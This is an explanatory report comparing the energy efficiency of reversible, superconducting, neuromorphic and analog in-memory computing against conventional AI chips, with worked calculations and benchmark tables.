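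Erasing an occasional checkpoint can therefore save energy overall. Suppose there is room for four checkpoints and an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step. Thumann and Soloveichik show that the best schedule for a long calculation repeats a block of nine reversible steps and one erasure, which advances the calculation by four stages. Each block uses as much energy as 9 + 8 = 17 reversible steps, or 4.25 per stage, while erasing every old checkpoint would use 9 per stage. If an erasure uses less energy than a reversible step, the best schedule erases every old checkpoint.

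Even a perfectly reversible program leaves its input in memory beside the answer, and overwriting that input with the next one erases it. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026) also find in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* that a circuit's layout affects how much heat it wastes beyond the Landauer limit. In their model, a circuit that combines n bits with AND gates in a fast, branching tree must waste extra heat in proportion to n, while a slow chain that takes the bits one at a time wastes only a fixed extra amount, regardless of n.

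AI depends on multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each product to a running total, which suits reversible logic fairly well. If the chip keeps both numbers, it can undo a step by subtracting their product from the total. This works exactly for whole numbers, but rounding numbers with a fractional part discards bits.

### Charging a wire slowly

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, explains why avoiding erasure is useful even now, when the Landauer limit is a tiny part of the energy that today's chips lose. A circuit can return the charge on a wire to the power supply only if its logic provides a path back. A gate that has erased the information has no such path, so the whole charge drains away and its energy is lost as heat.

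Connecting a wire of capacitance C to a fixed supply voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, whatever the resistance R of the transistor in between. Adiabatic switching raises the supply voltage gradually instead, over a time T, so that the wire's voltage stays just behind it. The current is CV/T, and the heat is

I²R × T = (CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

If the supply voltage rises over a time T that is 20 times RC, the loss is a tenth of the usual ½CV². Lowering the voltage just as slowly returns the charge to the supply.

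Doubling T halves both the energy lost per operation and the number of operations the chip performs each second, so the chip's power falls to a quarter. Two such chips do the work of the original at half the power. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) describes this tradeoff as promising for AI because AI's calculations can run in parallel.

At today's prices it would be a bad trade, because a second H100 would add $6,000 a year in hardware costs to save half of a $610 electricity bill. The trade improves if chips stop changing and become cheap. A $3,000 chip kept for 25 years costs $120 a year. If a reversible version cost the same and used as much energy at full speed, n of them running at 1/n of full speed would cost

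120n + 610/n dollars a year

The combined cost of hardware and energy is lowest with about two chips, at $545 a year instead of $730 with one. If the hardware cost only $12 a year per chip, seven chips would be best, cutting the total from $622 to about $171. Slow, reversible chips therefore make the most sense if conventional chips have stopped improving.

Reversible circuits could also make it easier to stack chips in layers, which heat now limits. A hundred reversible layers running at a tenth of full speed would do ten times the work of one full-speed layer while giving off the same total heat.

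#### Losses that remain

Transistors leak current throughout an operation, so slowing it down beyond some point wastes more energy than it saves. Other losses stay the same at any speed. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) simulated adiabatic gates for one of TSMC's manufacturing processes. As the supply voltage falls, the transistor that returns the charge switches off too early and leaves some of it on the wire. At reduced speeds, the gates still used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones. A companion study, *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026), reports energy savings of up to 3.83-fold for single gates and 5.3-fold for an adder.

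Such gains are smaller than what conventional chips may still achieve, and adiabatic circuits have drawbacks that may not show up when single gates are compared. Most of them carry each signal on a pair of wires with opposite values, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also charge one wire of each pair in every cycle, even if the signal hasn't changed. In a typical conventional circuit, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, so an adiabatic version might have to lose a tenth as much energy per switch to match its energy use. AI's arithmetic units switch more often than most circuits, so they would waste less energy this way. Thornton expects adiabatic logic to handle repetitive arithmetic while conventional logic handles control.

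Engineers also lack design software and still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton's tool converts an ordinary circuit design into an adiabatic one and searches for the version that uses the least energy. Its optional optimization steps improved 15 of 19 circuits that were not used to develop it, and the median result used 9% less energy than the tool's default design.

### What Ice River achieved

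The most advanced test so far is Ice River, a chip from the London start-up Vaire Computing. Earlier reversible chips relied on external power supplies. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, says Ice River is the first physical chip to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recycles energy. That supply is a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth like a pendulum.

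Vaire made the chip in a 22 nm process and ran it at 500 million cycles a second. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* measures success by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. Conventional logic has a factor of 1, and the fraction of energy saved is 1 − 1/factor. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives the results:

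| Test circuit | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Array of capacitors | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder | 1.41 | 29% |

The comparison was with a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly, not with a commercial processor. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told Clarke that the logic was simple and unoptimized because the engineers had concentrated on the resonator (*Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*). The result shows that energy recovery works on a real chip, but not that the chip would beat a well-designed conventional one at useful work.

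Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional silicon, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. A recovery factor of 4,000 would mean losing only 0.025% of the energy in each cycle, whereas Ice River's adder lost 71%. In Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025), Earley says the full gain could take 10 to 15 years. Raising the recovery factor from 1.41 to 4,000 in that time would require improvement of 70 to 120% a year, compared with about 40% for conventional AI chips.

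Frank's former group was more cautious. Its early results suggested a gain of up to nearly 400-fold over conventional CMOS with normal transistor leakage (Sandia National Laboratories, 2023). Vaire told von Hippel that it planned a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, but the news items on its website in November 2026 included no measurements from a second chip.

A 4,000-fold gain over Nvidia's Rubin would allow about 3 × 10^16 8-bit operations per joule. That is 25 times the ceiling Ho and colleagues estimated for conventional chips, but only a thousandth of what the Landauer limit would allow an ideal machine that erases bits.

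### The inductor problem

About a dozen research programs have made adiabatic test chips, and none has led to a commercial product. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, thinks the main reason is the inductor, the coil that stores energy between cycles. An inductor's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle, so a 4,000-fold recovery factor needs a Q of at least

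2π × 4,000 ≈ 25,000

Ordinary coils on silicon chips typically have a Q of 10 to 20, so they lose roughly a quarter to a half of the energy in every cycle, a loss that better logic can't make up for.

DeBenedictis proposes kinetic inductors, thin superconducting films that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. They lose very little energy and can sit close together without interfering. The inductor still has to handle about as much power as the original chip drew, because the same charge flows in and out of the logic. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of film could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer, and that about a square centimeter of reversible circuitry could replace a 14-watt conventional chip. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip that draws about 1,000 watts, would need hundreds of layers. The films also work only when very cold,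 so they would need refrigeration, as superconducting logic does.

### Superconducting logic

A superconductor carries current without resistance. The basic switch in superconducting logic, the Josephson junction, is a pair of superconductors separated by a barrier thin enough for current to cross. Up to a critical current, the junction has no resistance either. A slightly larger current makes it emit a voltage pulse that lasts a few trillionths of a second. Voltage multiplied by time is always 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds, a natural constant called the flux quantum. A pulse can stand for 1 and the absence of a pulse for 0. With a typical critical current of 0.1 milliamperes, one switch uses about

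10^-4 amperes × 2.07 × 10^-15 volt-seconds ≈ 2 × 10^-19 joules

Each bit in these circuits is always either 0 or 1, so they are not quantum computers, although they depend on quantum effects, as transistors do. Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026) point out in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation* that one popular design, the quantum flux parametron, operates in the classical regime despite its name.

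#### After paying for the refrigerator

Most superconducting circuits run at about 4.2 kelvin (−269 °C). Moving one watt of heat from there to a room at 300 kelvin takes at least (300 − 4.2)/4.2 ≈ 70 watts. The largest helium refrigerators need about 250 watts, and small laboratory coolers need thousands. At 250 watts per watt of heat, a switch that uses 2 × 10^-19 joules in the circuit uses 5 × 10^-17 joules with cooling included. In the industry roadmap that Frank and Edwards used, the energy of an ordinary logic signal levels off at about 2 × 10^-16 joules, only four times as much. Since a superconducting gate needs several junctions, the saving could disappear.

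Combining superconducting switches with slow, adiabatic operation is more promising. In 2019, researchers at Yokohama National University reported such an adder, which lost about 24 kT per junction, or 1.4 × 10^-21 joules. Including the energy for refrigeration, a gate of ten junctions would use about 3.5 × 10^-18 joules, about 60 times less than the ordinary signal. Tang and colleagues have since simulated a building block for logic gates that uses an average of 53.6 kT even though it erases information. They also found a faster and more reliable version that uses no more energy.

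#### Too little memory

Superconducting circuits are much less dense than transistor circuits. A loop that stores one flux quantum needs a certain product of inductance and current, so a smaller loop needs more current and therefore more energy per switch. The superconducting process that DeBenedictis uses as an example has wires at least 0.8 micrometers wide and 1 micrometer apart. That makes their pitch almost 40 times the distance between transistor gates on the newest chips.

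Memory is the biggest problem for superconducting computers. It was already a problem when IBM abandoned its Josephson computer in 1983. Josephson memories have mostly held thousands of bits, while a large AI model needs trillions. Fetching the data from ordinary memory outside the refrigerator would use energy and let heat in through the cables.

A new type of memory might eventually help. Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, represented a bit by the position of a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current around one flux quantum, in a niobium film. They pushed the vortex back and forth between two resting places with an oscillating current and calculated the work from changes in its magnetic field. In the best case, a cycle took about four times the Landauer limit for 4.2 kelvin. The oscillating current didn't erase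 the bit, but in simulations, erasing it took less than ten times the limit.

Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration shrinks this advantage considerably. If removing each watt of heat takes 250 watts of refrigeration power, ten times the cold limit becomes 10^-19 joules, about 35 times the Landauer limit at room temperature. That would still be excellent for a memory. Density is the bigger concern. If vortices had to be a micrometer apart to avoid disturbing one another, the 80 gigabytes of memory in an H100 would cover 0.64 square meters.

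### Are these new computing paradigms?

Reversible computing could be considered a new paradigm because it changes what happens to a circuit's energy, and with it the power supply, the timing and how programs must dispose of data they no longer need. Frank, at Sandia National Laboratories, calls it "an alternative paradigm for digital computation" in his slides.

The argument for counting reversible computing as conventional is that it is compatible with ordinary computing. Sandia National Laboratories can implement it in existing CMOS technology with different gates and clocking. Vaire plans to keep its chips' external interface conventional, so that existing compilers and operating systems work without modification.

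The share of energy a circuit recovers seems the most sensible test of whether it still counts as conventional. Ice River's adder still turned most of its energy into heat, so it is closer to an efficient conventional circuit than to a new kind of computing. A chip that recovered 99.9% of its energy would have passed the limit that defines conventional computing, even if it were made in the same factory.

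Superconducting logic uses no transistors, but most designs still use familiar logic gates and erase bits, so the Landauer limit applies to them.

Reversible logic would probably spread gradually. A chipmaker could first use it for the multipliers in an otherwise ordinary AI chip and extend it as the resonators improved, and there might never be a clear date when it replaced conventional computing.

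## Could brain-like chips replace conventional ones?

Reversible and superconducting circuits would reduce the energy used by each switching event. Neuromorphic chips, modeled on the brain, are meant to need fewer switching events and to move less data. In a brain, a synapse both stores the strength of a connection and passes signals across it, so the brain doesn't have to fetch that strength from a separate memory. A neuromorphic chip imitates this with many small cores. Each core simulates a group of neurons and keeps their weights, the learned strengths of their connections, in its own memory.

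The cores communicate through spikes, short messages sent when a neuron fires. Each core works only when spikes arrive, and no shared clock keeps the whole chip in step. Yousefzadeh (2025) explains in *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* that only 1 to 10% of the brain's neurons are usually active at any time, so a chip that handles only the active ones can skip most of the work.

### A spiking neuron, step by step

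The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a voltage V, which changes at each time step:

new V = β × old V + S

S is the sum of the weights of the spikes that have just arrived, and β is the fraction of the old voltage that the neuron keeps. When the voltage V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V returns to zero. Suppose β is 0.5, the threshold is 1 and the neuron receives one spike of weight 0.6 at every step. Its voltage goes from 0.6 to 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.9 and then to 1.05, so it fires at the third step. After a single spike, the voltage would fall from 0.6 to 0.3 and then 0.15, and the neuron would not fire. The neuron therefore responds to signals that arrive close together. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add the weight without multiplying it by the input.

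Now take a layer of 1,000 neurons, each connected to all 1,000 neurons in the next layer. An ordinary AI chip multiplies and adds a million times to pass signals from one layer to the next. If only 5% of the neurons fire, a neuromorphic chip makes 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 additions, a twentieth as many. But a spike carries less information than a number, so the network may need several time steps to do the same job. Each addition also uses extra energy because the chip has to look up where the spike goes. Roughly,

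energy relative to an ordinary chip = share of neurons firing × time steps × overhead per operation

With 5% of neurons firing, four time steps and twofold overhead, the result is 0.05 × 4 × 2 = 0.4, a saving of 60%. If 12.5% of neurons fire, the result is 1 and there is no saving.

The messages use energy too. On the SpiNNaker2 chip, described below, a spike travels as a packet of at least 40 bits, most of which identify the neuron that sent it. An ordinary chip could send every neuron's output as an 8-bit number in a fixed order, with no labels. Spikes therefore reduce traffic only if fewer than one neuron in five fires at each step.

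### New architecture, same transistors

Most of the leading neuromorphic chips are digital CMOS. SpiNNaker2 even simulates its neurons in software on 152 small processors of a type common in household electronics. Yousefzadeh explains that digital designs can move easily to newer manufacturing processes, while analog circuits need redesigning each time and become more sensitive to noise as they shrink.

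A digital neuromorphic chip changes how many operations a task takes and how far the data travel. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues estimated for CMOS still applies to each operation, because operating a switch or sending a signal a given distance along a wire takes the same energy as in a conventional chip.

### What the brain's 20 watts prove

A common argument for neuromorphic chips is that the brain does a lot with little power. Yousefzadeh notes that a honeybee navigates, communicates and learns on less than a thousandth of a watt. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) put the human brain's power use at 17 to 20 watts and its lead over classical computing at nearly a factor of ten. Some people conclude that digital chips can never match the brain.

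Carlsmith's central estimate, 10^15 operations a second, allows a rough check. At 20 watts, the brain would perform

10^15 / 20 = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule

The table compares this with Nvidia's Rubin and with the central estimate of the CMOS ceiling.

| System | Operations per joule | Relative to the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin, 16-bit | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1/29 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1/7 |
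| Rubin, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10^13 | 1/3 |
| Brain, central estimate | 5 × 10^13 | 1 |
| CMOS ceiling, 4-bit | 4.7 × 10^15 | about 90 |

By this measure, a late-2026 AI chip is already within a factor of about three of the brain at 4-bit precision. If efficiency keeps growing by 40% a year, chips will close that gap in less than four years. Even if conventional chips improve only tenfold, they will be about three times as efficient as the brain. On the central estimates, the 20-watt argument therefore fails as a claim about operations per joule.

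However, the comparison with the brain is weaker than it looks. Carlsmith's main estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. At the low end, Nvidia's Rubin chip is already 30 times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end, the brain's efficiency is about equal to the limit for CMOS chips.

The operations also differ. Carlsmith counted the operations a computer would need to reproduce the brain's signals, not operations the brain itself performs. If reproducing a signal takes 100 operations instead of one, the same brain's score is a hundred times higher.

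The most damaging objection is that the brain's 20 watts cover memory and communication, while a chip's rated speed assumes that data arrive on time. Katti and colleagues cite an estimate that the gray matter of the cortex uses 1.67 watts for communication and only about 0.05 for computation. To see how much this matters for chips, consider an H100 running a language model with 3 billion parameters for one user. In a test that IBM published in 2024, it produced 0.58 word fragments per joule. Counting the prompt, which was as long as the answer, each fragment took about 12 billion operations, so the chip performed

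0.58 × 1.2 × 10^10 ≈ 7 × 10^9 operations per joule

That is about 1/200 of its rated efficiency and 1/7,000 of the brain's. IBM probably exaggerated the gap by assuming that the H100 always drew its full 700 watts. Serving 16 users at once also made the chip eight times as efficient. Still, the brain's advantage today comes largely from how it stores and moves information, which neuromorphic designers try to copy.

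The gap is similar for learning. Patel and Singh cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, about as much energy as 240 human brains use in their first 30 years. However, a developer can copy a trained model, while each person has to learn from scratch.

### The largest machines

Intel's research chip Loihi 2 simulates up to a million neurons on 1.5 to 2.5 watts. Its cores run independently but synchronize at the end of each time step. Hala Point, the largest Loihi 2 system, combines 1,152 chips. Zhejiang University in China announced a machine of similar size, Darwin Monkey, in 2025. The largest SpiNNaker2 system is at the Technical University of Dresden, and its builders are still developing the software to use it at full scale.

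| System | Chips | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1,152 | about 1 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W |
| Darwin Monkey | 960 | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W |
| SpiNNaker2, Dresden | about 35,000 | about 5 billion, at 150,000 per chip | – | – |

The human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, about 800 times as many as Hala Point. It also has about 100,000 times as many synapses per watt, although chips can update each synapse much more often.

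### Where the savings appear and where they vanish

Measurements on real chips show large savings on some tasks and losses on others. The main results for SpiNNaker2 come from *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026), and the results for language models on Loihi 2 come from *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *Hardware-Aware Fine-Tuning of Spiking Q-Networks on the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Platform* (2025) tested simple control problems, and *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) tested noise removal. The Jetson in the table is a small Nvidia computer for robots and other devices, and the A100 is the data center chip that preceded the H100.

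| Task | Chip | Compared with | Energy relative to the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | SpiNNaker2 | Consumer GPU | 1/24 |
| Removing noise from live audio | Loihi 2 | Jetson | 1/32 to 1/3 |
| Small event-based language model | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | 1/18 |
| One list of numbers times a small table of weights | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | 1/21 |
| Writing text for one user | Loihi 2 | H100, same model | 1/24 |
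| Reading a prompt of 16,000 word fragments | Loihi 2 | H100, same model | 4 |
| Multiplying two large tables | SpiNNaker2 | A100 | 4 |

The two rows comparing Loihi 2 with the H100 use the same 370-million-parameter model. When the H100 generates text for a single user, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. When it processes a long prompt, it uses each fetched weight thousands of times, so fetching adds very little time per token. Serving many users at once has a similar effect.

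SpiNNaker2 has a further problem with large tables because its own memory holds only about 20 megabytes. It must load larger layers from ordinary memory over a slow connection. In the table's last row, it took about 700 times as long as the A100. When all its data is on the chip, SpiNNaker2 performs up to 2.8 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule, about as many as each of several conventional chips for small devices.

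Audio, video and touch suit neuromorphic hardware better because little changes from one moment to the next. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) describes the energy savings as most reliable in always-on sensors. The advantage shrinks as more neurons fire, because sending more spikes uses more energy. SpiNNaker2 draws less than a quarter of a watt when idle, while the A100 drew over 100 watts even on the smallest test layer.

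#### The cost of getting data in and out

*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Nourse and Quinn, July 2026) shows how much an energy comparison depends on which steps are counted. The paper describes a spiking network that produces repeating movements of the kind a walking robot needs. Simulating 150 time steps used 0.3 to 0.8 millijoules on the neuromorphic chip SpiNNaker2, compared with 2.1 to 2.6 joules on an ordinary processor and 15 to 18 joules on a consumer GPU, a saving of three to four orders of magnitude. But preparing the network, loading it and reading out the results used 10 to 100 times as much energy with SpiNNaker2 as with the other two.

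For short runs, this overhead outweighs the savings. It would be negligible for a robot that loaded its network once and ran it for hours. The savings are probably overstated, because the researchers didn't optimize the code for the conventional chips. The GPU took 2.4 milliseconds per step whether the network was tiny or a hundred times larger, which suggests that it spent most of that time on software overhead instead of arithmetic.

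### Language models on brain-like chips

The Loihi 2 model is the clearest test of a modern language model on spiking hardware. Abreu and colleagues used a model in which every weight is −c, 0 or c, so the chip can replace multiplication with addition. They put each of the model's 24 main blocks on a separate chip. The model generated 41.5 word fragments per second and used 405 millijoules per fragment. Conventional models of similar size running on a Jetson generated about 15 fragments per second and used at least 719 millijoules per fragment.

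A twofold saving is modest, and the comparison favored Loihi 2. The Jetson ran its models at 16-bit precision, and Abreu and colleagues left out the first and last layers, which convert between words and numbers. The last layer alone would need about seven more chips. Connecting 24 chips raised the energy to seven times the 59 millijoules estimated from a single chip. The model on Loihi 2 was also less capable, averaging 39.6% on a set of language tests. A conventional model with 500 million parameters, from the same family as one that ran on the Jetson, scored 51.1%.

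#### NorthPole against the H100

IBM's NorthPole chip has a brain-like layout but doesn't compute with spikes. Its 256 cores do ordinary arithmetic on 2-, 4- or 8-bit numbers, with all the weights in memory beside them, so it is a conventional chip by almost any definition. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) compared it with four GPUs on a 3-billion-parameter model.

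| Chip | Requests at once | Word fragments per joule | NorthPole's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 0.58 | 73-fold |
| H100 | 16 | 4.78 | 9-fold |
| A100 | 64 | 7.98 | 5-fold |
| L4, a low-power GPU | 64 | 19.18 | 2-fold |
| NorthPole | 28 | 42.19 | – |

The 73-fold figure applies only when an H100 serves a single user, which leaves most of its capacity unused. NorthPole also calculated with 4-bit numbers while the GPUs used 16-bit ones, but its 12-nanometer manufacturing process is several generations older than theirs. Some advantage would probably remain in a fair test, and Appuswamy and colleagues attribute it mainly to NorthPole's fast on-chip memory.

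That memory is also NorthPole's main limitation, because each chip holds only 224 megabytes, about 1/360 of the memory attached to an H100. In *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) needed 84 cards for a model with 8 billion parameters, and they calculate that one with 120 billion would need 440. At that second ratio, a model with a trillion parameters would fill about 3,700 cards, or 13 racks.

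The 84-card system drew 10 kilowatts and produced about one word fragment per joule, compared with 42 per joule for the smaller model. The drop comes partly from the larger model, partly from counting the power used by the whole servers, and partly from the layout. Each request passes through about 80 stages in turn, and the system has room for only 28 requests, so most of the cards are idle at any moment.

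Each of those 28 requests can be up to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long, so the system can handle about 57,000 tokens in total. One AI agent on a long task could use all of them.

### Why spiking networks are hard to train

Developers train ordinary networks by adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This requires knowing how a small change in a weight affects the output. In the example above, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.61 changes the voltages slightly, but the neuron still fires at the third step. Because the output stays the same, developers can't tell from it whether to raise or lower the weight. Researchers work around this by treating the neuron during training as if it responded smoothly, which works but introduces errors.

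Spiking networks are also hard to train because the computer must process the time steps in order and remember the state of every neuron at each one. Yousefzadeh calls training them on GPUs extremely slow. Running them on GPUs is also inefficient. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) describes a spiking language model with 194 million parameters that used about three times as much energy per word fragment as a similar GPT-2 model on the same GPU, mainly because it ran at a quarter of the speed.

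Another approach is to train an ordinary network and convert it into a spiking one that represents each value by a number of spikes. Representing the 16 levels of a 4-bit number this way takes 15 time steps, which can cancel the energy savings. *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) estimates that a spiking version of one part of GPT-2 would save 85% of the energy in small models but only 65% in the largest, because larger models need more time steps.

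Most neuromorphic chips therefore run networks trained on GPUs. SpiNNaker2 is a partial exception. Scholze and colleagues report that training a small spiking network on it took 31% as much energy per step as on a consumer GPU. Nobody has shown a similar saving for a network close to the size of a leading language model.

### What advocates reply

Advocates object that these tests use networks that developers designed for GPUs. Scholze and colleagues note that AI models are becoming sparser anyway. Some models now divide their weights among many small "experts" and use only a few for each word fragment, which creates scattered, irregular work that GPUs handle badly. The event-based language model in the table supports the advocates' case, though it was small and took eight times as long as on the A100. Katti and colleagues cite a bolder estimate, that spiking versions of today's networks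 could need 10,000 times less computing. That is a prediction about algorithms, and no chip has demonstrated it on a large model.

A better reply is that the brain-like chips are made with old manufacturing processes. SpiNNaker2 uses a 22-nanometer process and NorthPole a 12-nanometer one, so moving to a current process should make both considerably more efficient. But the chips they were tested against are also out of date, since Rubin has replaced the H100 and calculates with 4-bit numbers.

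Even Katti and colleagues, who favor neuromorphic computing, think data centers are unlikely to run racks of such chips alongside Nvidia's soon. They expect the chips to be used first in sensors, robots and battery-powered devices. These devices are a real market, but leading AI models don't run on them.

If brain-like chips succeed in data centers, conventional chips may adopt their techniques. NorthPole saves energy by placing memory beside the arithmetic units, without using spikes, and Rubin already runs faster when it can skip zeros.

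## Could analog or optical computing replace digital arithmetic?

Most brain-like chips put memory next to the arithmetic units but still calculate with bits. Analog in-memory computing uses the memory cells themselves to do a neural network's multiplications, and optical processors do them with light. Both count as new computing paradigms.

### How a memory array multiplies

An analog array is a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, which measures how easily current flows through the cell. The chip applies each input as a voltage along one row. Each cell then passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up on a shared wire (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026, *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*).

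Take two inputs, 0.2 and 0.1 volts, and four cells with conductances in microsiemens (one microsiemens passes one microampere per volt).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 | 20 |
| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 30 | 40 |

The columns deliver

column 1: 10 × 0.2 + 30 × 0.1 = 5 microamperes
column 2: 20 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.1 = 8 microamperes

All the multiplications and additions happen at once, and no weight leaves its cell.

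Now suppose the cell that should hold 30 actually holds 33. Column 1 delivers 5.3 microamperes, 6% too much, but column 2 is still correct. The cell keeps its wrong value, so repeating the calculation and averaging the results would not remove the error.

Errors like this are normal. Phase-change memory, a common choice, stores a weight in a material whose conductance depends on how its atoms are arranged. The chip repeatedly sends a pulse and measures the conductance until it is close to the target, but some error always remains. The conductance then drifts over the following days, and every reading adds a little noise.

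### What precision costs

Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate with a variance of kT/C. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) expresses analog noise in bits by finding the digital precision whose rounding errors would have the same variance. Rounding a voltage range V to 2^b levels gives errors with a variance of (V/2^b)²/12, so the two are equal when

kT/C = V² / (12 × 4^b), or CV² = 12 kT × 4^b

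The energy needed to charge the capacitor is proportional to CV², so each extra bit of precision takes four times as much energy. The energy of a digital multiplication grows far more slowly. Under the square rule that Ho and colleagues used, going from 8 to 9 bits raises it by only 27%.

The table compares the energy, in joules, of adding up 256 products. The analog column shows the thermal minimum from the formula. The digital columns show the energy of 512 operations on Nvidia's Rubin and at the estimated ceiling for conventional chips.

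| Precision | Analog minimum | Rubin | Conventional ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1.3 × 10^-17 | 3.4 × 10^-11 | 1.1 × 10^-13 |
| 8 bits | 3.3 × 10^-15 | 6.7 × 10^-11 | 4.3 × 10^-13 |
| 12 bits | 8.3 × 10^-13 | – | 9.8 × 10^-13 |
| 16 bits | 2.1 × 10^-10 | 3.0 × 10^-10 | 1.8 × 10^-12 |

At 8 bits, the minimum energy for analog computing is about 20,000 times lower than what Rubin uses. At 16 bits the two are nearly equal, and a conventional chip at its efficiency ceiling would match the analog minimum at about 12 bits. The table favors analog computing because it compares a theoretical minimum with a working chip, but it still shows why analog hardware could suit AI, which can work with 4 to 8 bits, and would be a poor choice for most scientific computing.

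*Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of inexact computing, also finds that analog circuits tend to lose their energy advantage at higher precision, and that they can take up more area because they usually can't use the smallest transistors. *The Norton Theorem for Quantum Circuits and Systems* (2026) plots the same crossover and shows that 1/f noise, a slow fluctuation in electronic devices, further limits circuits of a fixed area.

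### Why conversion eats the savings

The rest of the computer is digital, so one converter has to turn each input into a voltage and another has to measure the current from each column. If each measurement takes one picojoule and covers 512 operations, as it would in an array with 256 rows, the array could perform at most 5 × 10^14 operations per joule. With only 16 rows, the limit falls to 3 × 10^13, about four times Rubin's 8-bit efficiency. Both limits exclude the energy used by everything else on the chip.

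Chen, Chen and Verma (2026) explain in *IMC-CLINIC* why taller arrays need finer converters. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of rows, but a typical sum grows only with the square root, because positive and negative products mostly cancel. With 1,024 rows, typical sums occupy about 1/32 of the converter's range, so a 9-bit converter with 512 levels has only about 16 levels for most of the results. Quadrupling the rows halves the share of the range in use, so the converter needs another bit to compensate. If thermal noise limits the converter, that extra bit quadruples the converter's energy use and cancels the benefit of the taller array.

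Large energy savings are still possible. Chen and two colleagues cite analog accelerators that perform 1.28 × 10^14 8-bit operations per joule, compared with 5 × 10^12 for digital arithmetic of a similar manufacturing generation at the same voltage. All three work at Princeton University, the analog chip company EnCharge AI, or both. The analog figure is about 17 times Rubin's, but Rubin's covers a complete processor with its memory.

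Karfakis and Gupta cite higher projections for whole systems, of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of an A100, provided the model fits in the arrays. But the A100 dates from 2020, and Rubin is already about five times as efficient at 8-bit precision, which would reduce the projected advantage to roughly 8 to 29 times. Conventional chips can still improve by about that much, so an analog chip that took 15 years to reach the market might no longer have an advantage.

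### Can language models tolerate the noise?

IBM has used an analog chip to run a small language model. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* reports that the chip stored all 7.1 million of the model's distinct weights in 28.3 million phase-change memory devices, about four per weight. The model's average score on seven language tests was 1.8% below that of the digital version. Leading models have on the order of a trillion weights, more than 100,000 times as many.

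Evidence for larger models comes mostly from simulation. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) simulated how Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion) would perform with the errors of a real 64-core IBM chip. The team then trained a copy of each model to tolerate those errors. The original generated 20 billion word fragments of text, and the copy learned to match the original's predictions while software added random errors to the copy's weights. The software also clipped unusually large weights, which helped more than the added errors did. Retraining Phi-3-mini took 96 GPUs about 230 hours.

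The table gives scores in percent. The average covers nine tests, including the mathematics test GSM8K, which has its own columns.

| Version | Phi-3-mini, average | Phi-3-mini, mathematics | Llama-3.2-1B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, digital | 70.0 | 79.9 | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Original, analog noise | 62.0 | 58.5 | 35.7 | 22.6 |
| Retrained, analog noise | 66.2 | 71.4 | 40.9 | 30.8 |
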